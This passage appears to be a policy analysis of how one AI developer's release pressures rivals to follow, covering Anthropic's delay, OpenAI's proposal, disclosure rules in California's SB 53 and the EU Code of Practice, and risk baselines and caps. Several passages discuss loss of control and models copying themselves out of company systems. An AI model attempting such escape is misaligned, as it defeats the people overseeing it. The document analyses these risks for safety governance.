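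OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which developers could relax as safety techniques improve. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The essay announced no new pause and referred only to the one in September.

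OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text, and decided to publish its own scores over time, although they are commercially sensitive. If rivals did the same, each could see whether the others were still advancing, but not how well their safeguards worked.

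Amodei's essay probably didn't influence the content of OpenAI's, although the timing makes OpenAI's look like a reply. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the proposal to an essay of 22 November, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of AI progress and of how well people can monitor models. OpenAI was therefore working on the idea at least eight days before Amodei published. Amodei's essay may still have influenced when OpenAI published its own.

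Some reports merged the two statements. 程 wrote on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced "this Tuesday", 1 December, that they were putting the brakes on AI. Both companies published on Monday in the United States, and only Anthropic announced a delay. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), which appeared on Tuesday morning in China, gives the American date and distinguishes Anthropic's delay from OpenAI's proposal. A developer that relied on the merged version would believe that two leading rivals had slowed down, when Anthropic had delayed a model and OpenAI had only made a proposal.

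DeepSeek published its 12-page policy on when to withhold a model's weights on 3 December, the same day as 程's article. It can't have written the policy in response to two essays published only three days earlier, and the outside assessment of its V4-Pro model came out on 25 November, before either essay. DeepSeek could still have been responding to the summer's incidents or to earlier calls for restraint. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has set up a team to study the alignment of its models and the risks of more capable ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Both steps are cautious, but neither company announced that it would train more slowly.

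### Those who carried on

Google signed the White House accord but announced no comparable delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, which Amodei gave as a reason to slow down.

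Google's conduct is consistent with what Hassabis said in January, because he was asked about a pause that every competitor would join. The four releases also don't show how fast Google was training its next model. It could have slowed down in private, just as Anthropic began its delay before the delay became public. But other developers can't count on restraint they can't see, and a rival that releases four models in about a month still looks to them like it is racing.

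Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He also says the best American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a long pause by American companies alone could use up that lead too. He concludes that only a law can make everyone comply.

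### Do the warnings serve the companies that give them?

Critics see a more selfish reason to ask for laws. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments shouldn't let AI companies form a "safety cartel". OpenAI and Anthropic spend huge sums on their models, and cheaper rivals are catching up. A report by Mozilla in September put the best open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that the calls for a slowdown came just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American prices. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that when regulation is made for companies with many lawyers, those companies get to write it and keep others out.

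The timing of Anthropic's announcement raises the same suspicion. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that the announcement came eleven days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation in history. Investors in the flotation bought their shares before Amodei told the public that the next model would be late.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its principles, and he describes the recent delays as costly. He also wants the law to cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups but not one about to catch up. Von Thun and Loke both accept that the companies' worries about safety are genuine, but object that the companies also have commercial reasons to take the same position.

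We can separate the two motives by looking at whom each measure would hurt. Amodei also wants tighter limits on China's access to chips and data centres, which would mainly hurt Anthropic's competitors, so his support for them reveals little about his motives. A compulsory wait before a much more capable model can help build its successor would most hurt whoever is in front and give followers time to catch up. Anthropic is among the leaders, so it would be unlikely to propose such a wait purely out of self-interest. The six-week delay hurts Anthropic somewhat whether or not anyone follows, so it is better evidence of real concern than either essay.

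## What can keep one developer's step from becoming everyone's?

Most of the restraint in 2026 followed accidents and lasted only weeks. A more durable remedy would have to weaken developers' reasons for following a rival's release with their own. Publishing test results can help when developers treat earlier releases as evidence of safety, and measuring risk against a fixed baseline can help when they argue that the danger already exists. Neither helps much when a developer follows because it is losing customers, though the first mover can reduce that loss a little by how it times and publicizes its launch.

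### One published test

Suppose five developers decide in turn, each with a 70% accurate test, as in the earlier model, and the first two have released. An independent evaluator with an equally accurate test then publishes a "dangerous" result. The table shows how likely the third developer thinks the system is to be safe, and what that developer does.

| | Its own test reads "safe" | Its own test reads "dangerous" |
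|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | 93%, releases | 70%, releases |
| One "dangerous" result published | 84%, releases | 50%, follows its own test and holds back |

The publication breaks the cascade, so the later developers' own tests affect their decisions again. Without it, the last three developers would all release the system. With it, an average of 1.3 of them release the system if it is dangerous. If the system is safe and the evaluator was wrong, an average of 2.5 release it, because most of their own tests come back "safe".

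In this example, publishing the first two developers' results would change nothing, because rivals can already infer them from the releases. The third developer's result is the first that rivals can't infer this way, so a disclosure rule has to cover followers as well as first movers. Real rivals would still benefit from seeing the first mover's results, because they don't know how good its tests were or how much risk it was willing to accept.

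Two sets of rules already require some disclosure. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. A rival could learn from such a summary that the tests went well without learning whether those tests were right 70% or 99% of the time.

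The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to what the Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Developers that sign up send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, including random samples of its answers in tests. They publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

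The Code's rules for after a release come closer to the independent evaluator in the example. Developers must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Those findings come too late to affect the first release, but they could reach the third developer in time.

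The Code also requires a developer to update its report if a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, including a rival's, seriously undermines its case that its own model is safe enough. Google's framework has given more weight to an absence of harm. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Google may relax the security of a model no more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". A company applying that test could be reassured simply because nobody had looked hard enough for harm. The EU rule would correct this only if companies heard about one another's near misses, but under the Code they send incident reports to the authorities, not to rivals.

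### What holdouts could add

California's public reports and the EU's reports to the AI Office are both due when a developer releases a model. A developer that tests a system and decides against releasing it therefore need not publish anything. Suppose five developers each test a dangerous system, using tests that are right 70% of the time. On average, 3.5 of the results will be "dangerous" and 1.5 will be "safe". If each developer follows its own test and only those that release publish, the public sees only the "safe" results. Medical journals dealt with a similar bias by requiring researchers to register trials before starting them. If developers registered safety tests the same way, outsiders would at least notice a missing result.

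Waiting for release also means a long period without information about models that companies are already using. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the summaries are confidential, so they can't influence a rival's decision.

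A developer that holds back could supply the missing information by explaining why, though an honest explanation can make following look either safer or riskier. In the earlier example, one developer releases a system and four stay silent, each of which was 50% likely to have had a system ready. An observer puts the chance that the system is safe at 44%. If one of the four then reveals that it tested its own version and got a "dangerous" result, the estimate falls to 31%. If it says instead that it had nothing to release, the estimate rises to 51%.

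Rivals may also doubt the explanation. A company that is behind would like the leader to slow down, and it can hide its own delay by saying that its tests came out badly. An outside evaluator could confirm the result, but the holdout would have to give the evaluator access to an unannounced model and would reveal its progress to competitors and investors.

Publishing results can speed rivals up, too. From a detailed report on a dangerous capability, they can learn that it is within reach and how testers elicited it. A favourable result may prompt a rival to go ahead with a release it had been delaying. Developers could reduce the first problem by publishing the verdict and the test's error rate while showing the method only to regulators and trusted evaluators. Rivals would then have to rely on someone else's judgement of the test's quality.

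Explanations also don't stop a rival that wants the business. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the agreement left broad room for military use. OpenAI knew that Anthropic had refused and why, although the dispute was about acceptable uses rather than test results.

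### Dated baselines, moving baselines and caps

A follower can claim that its release adds almost no risk only by comparing it with the world after the first developer's move. If the comparison is with a date before that move, the move doesn't affect the result. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons works this way, unlike a baseline that shifts with each rival's release. Regulators could also cap the total increase in risk from all developers since a certain date.

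The table applies these rules to two cases. The first is the earlier weapon example, in which a novice's chance of success is 1% with 2023 technology, 4% with a rival's open-weight model and 4.4% with the follower's. In the second, six developers each want to release a model that has an independent 0.3% chance of causing a loss of control.

| Rule | The follower's model and the weapon | Six models and loss of control |
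|---|---|---|
| Dated baseline: no model may add more than 0.5 percentage points to the 2023 risk | Blocked, because it adds 3.4 points | All six allowed, for a total of about 1.8 points |
| Moving baseline: no model may add more than 0.5 points to the present risk | Allowed, because it adds 0.4 points | All six allowed, for a total of about 1.8 points |
| Cap: all models together may add no more than 1 point to the 2023 risk | Blocked, because the rival has already exceeded the cap | Three allowed, with the fourth blocked |

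Anthropic's dated baseline suits the danger it applies to, the weapon, because there it gives the same answer as a cap. The same rule would do much less against loss of control, because it judges models one at a time and doesn't account for their combined risk.

A moving baseline is weakest after a large first step. Williams and colleagues distinguish sudden erosion of safety standards, in which one defector causes many companies to lower their safeguards at once, from risk creep, which is gradual. Limiting the size of each step slows risk creep but does nothing to stop sudden erosion if the defector ignores the limit, because the other companies then measure their own steps from the new level. Williams and colleagues conclude that comparisons with competitors need much more analysis and public discussion before anyone accepts them as best practice.

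*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes the related criticism that Microsoft's risk assessment depends on how much risk other companies will tolerate, because it uses existing open-weight models as a comparison.

Fixed dates also have problems. In the weapon example, the dated baseline keeps the follower's product off the market to prevent an increase of only 0.4 points. Legitimate users lose access, and most of the danger remains. The rule is easier to defend if the next five followers would each add another 0.4 points, or if a firm refusal makes others less likely to follow. A test against 2023 also becomes harder to run each year, because it needs a comparison group limited to 2023 tools.

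Some thresholds compare a model with people, so a rival's release can't change them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, includes a threshold for models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. A model reaches the threshold if, half the time, it can solve hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Someone would still have to decide whether eight hours was the right limit, and update it if defenders became much stronger or weaker.

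A cap would be the hardest rule to enforce, because nobody can measure the risk of a model's escape to a tenth of a percentage point. It could also encourage developers to move first. If three models fit under the cap and six developers have one nearly ready, each has a reason to release before the cap is reached, and the developers that test longest miss out. Fishing fleets have raced like this under shared catch limits. Regulators in several fisheries responded by giving each boat its own share, but AI developers would probably find it much harder to agree on shares, especially with companies in other countries.

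The Frontier Model Forum suggests a compromise in which developers promise safeguards at least as strict as the current level across the industry, and share enough about their own safeguards for others to know what that level is. This would help if the "current level" meant that of the best or the typical company, but if it meant that of the least protective, a single careless release could still lower the requirement for everyone. The EU's Code leans towards the stricter reading. In many cases it calls for developers to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

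### California's exclusion

Senate Bill 53 doesn't let a developer leave dangerous information out of its assessment of catastrophic risk because a rival's model already provides it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

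The definition excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. A textbook or public website can therefore make information exempt, but a rival's chatbot, an open-weight foundation model or the developer's own previous foundation model can't. If a rival's model were the only public source for a crucial step in making a weapon, a follower would still have to count its own model's help with that step.

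The exclusion also applies only to information a model outputs. A developer can't use it to disregard a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack or escape control, even if the methods are on a public website.

California's baseline excludes other general-purpose models, but it isn't fixed at a date, so it can move as those models' answers spread across the web. If people posted the rival's instructions on an ordinary website, a developer could argue that the instructions were now available from a source other than a foundation model. A specialised biology model might also count as another source, because it isn't designed for general use.

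A follower could also use the words "materially contribute" to revive the "already out there" argument. It might say that its model contributed nothing material to an attack because the attacker could have got equally good help from a rival. The law's definitions don't cover the phrase, so courts might have to decide what it means. They would then face the same problem as with the five asbestos mines.

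Even on a strict reading, the law affects mainly what developers assess and disclose. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose their own risk thresholds, and these requirements don't forbid a clause that lets them respond to competitors. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Lowering a safeguard under an existing clause might not count as such a change. The developer also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it has reason to be careful about claiming that a release adds no danger.

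### What the EU allows

The EU's Code lets a developer do less testing and reporting for a model it considers "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer must make this comparison separately for each type of risk, so a model might qualify on cyberattack risk but not on loss of control.

A model can serve as a reference only if it has passed the Code's full risk assessment and the AI Office has received the report on it, or if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also have enough information about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. The Code assumes that a developer has enough information about its own models, but it assumes this for a rival's model only if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including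 the model's weights.

That rules out most closed models from competitors. An open-weight release can meet the requirement for access to weights, but the weights alone may not reveal how the rival trained the model or what it is prone to do. An older open model might qualify without having passed an assessment, because models on the market before July 2025 are exempt from that condition.

The new model must pose no materially different danger and score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Developers may also disregard small capability gains that don't materially raise the risk. They must leave a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model later no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

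If a model qualifies, its developer can skip independent external evaluation before release, later access for outside evaluators, and the public summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the regular six-month updates. These exemptions save effort when a developer releases a smaller version of a model it knows well, but they also reduce the independent results that could correct a mistaken industry consensus.

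Repeated comparisons could allow risk creep. Suppose each model is 2% more capable than its reference and then becomes the reference for the next. After ten steps, the latest model is about 22% more capable than the first, though each comparison showed only a minor increase. The Code doesn't explicitly forbid such a chain. A developer that took the safety-margin rule seriously would compare the latest model with the first as well as with the one before it.

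The Code exempts a model from all of its requirements for protection against theft if the model is less capable than any model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for preventing theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one they can download for free. But the free model doesn't need to have passed any safety assessment. If one company released the weights of a stronger model, every other company could stop applying these protections to its weaker ones.

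The wording is ambiguous when models have different strengths. A closed model might do worse than the best open one on most tasks and still be better at designing a pathogen. If "inferior" means inferior overall, the exemption could cover a model worth stealing. METR's draft framework includes the same exemption, so a company that used the draft as a template would adopt it. However, METR says the draft doesn't represent its recommendations beyond what regulations require.

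The exemption also covers more than theft. The security requirements it lifts include isolating a model so that it can't copy itself out of the company's systems. A freely available model doesn't make another model's escape any less dangerous. The "already out there" argument is weakest for risks like this one, which add up across models. Developers would still have to address loss of control under the Code's separate safety requirements.

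Even with these exemptions, a developer may release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. But developers set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves, and have to justify them to the AI Office. The Code includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers in its description of the danger from weapons, but doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the world before AI or with rivals' latest models. A follower could therefore argue that the first mover had already lowered the barriers.

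### Making the first move smaller

A first mover can also try to give its rivals less reason to hurry. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was concerned that the launch would set off a race in which safety standards fell, bad practices spread and AI development sped up. It called this acceleration risk, and gave it as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch.

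OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how the timing of the launch, the publicity and how it sold the model would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months and using a quieter communications strategy than it had for GPT-3, an earlier model, would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI described this kind of forecasting as experimental. It launched the model in March without waiting the extra six months.

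A delay might have achieved less than the forecasters expected, because Google was already responding to ChatGPT. It opened Bard to the public a week after GPT-4 came out. Waiting also works only while no one else takes the step. If a less careful rival had released a similar model during the extra six months, OpenAI would have lost its lead, and the first developer to release such a model would have had weaker safeguards.

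OpenAI reported that recent releases had shown that quiet launches could have limited effect, especially when a model offered new abilities that people could easily use. Users can publicize a product themselves by showing one another what it does. A separate OpenAI analysis found that GPT-4 would affect international stability mainly by increasing demand for competitors' products in other countries. A successful product would therefore create customers for competitors even if its developer never advertised it.

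A quiet launch can also conflict with disclosure. A developer that wants little attention has a reason to publish less about its tests, and rivals learn less from the model's record when the developer limits the number of users.

Still, reducing the commercial shock could change some decisions. In the earlier example, a rival's launch made waiting cost a firm half its profit, which raised the highest probability of danger it would accept from 10% to 15%. If a quieter launch made waiting cost only a quarter of its profit, the firm would accept up to 12.5%. If it thought there was a 13% chance that its product was dangerous, it would follow the loud launch but not the quiet one. At 11% it would follow either, although it would have held back if nobody had moved first.
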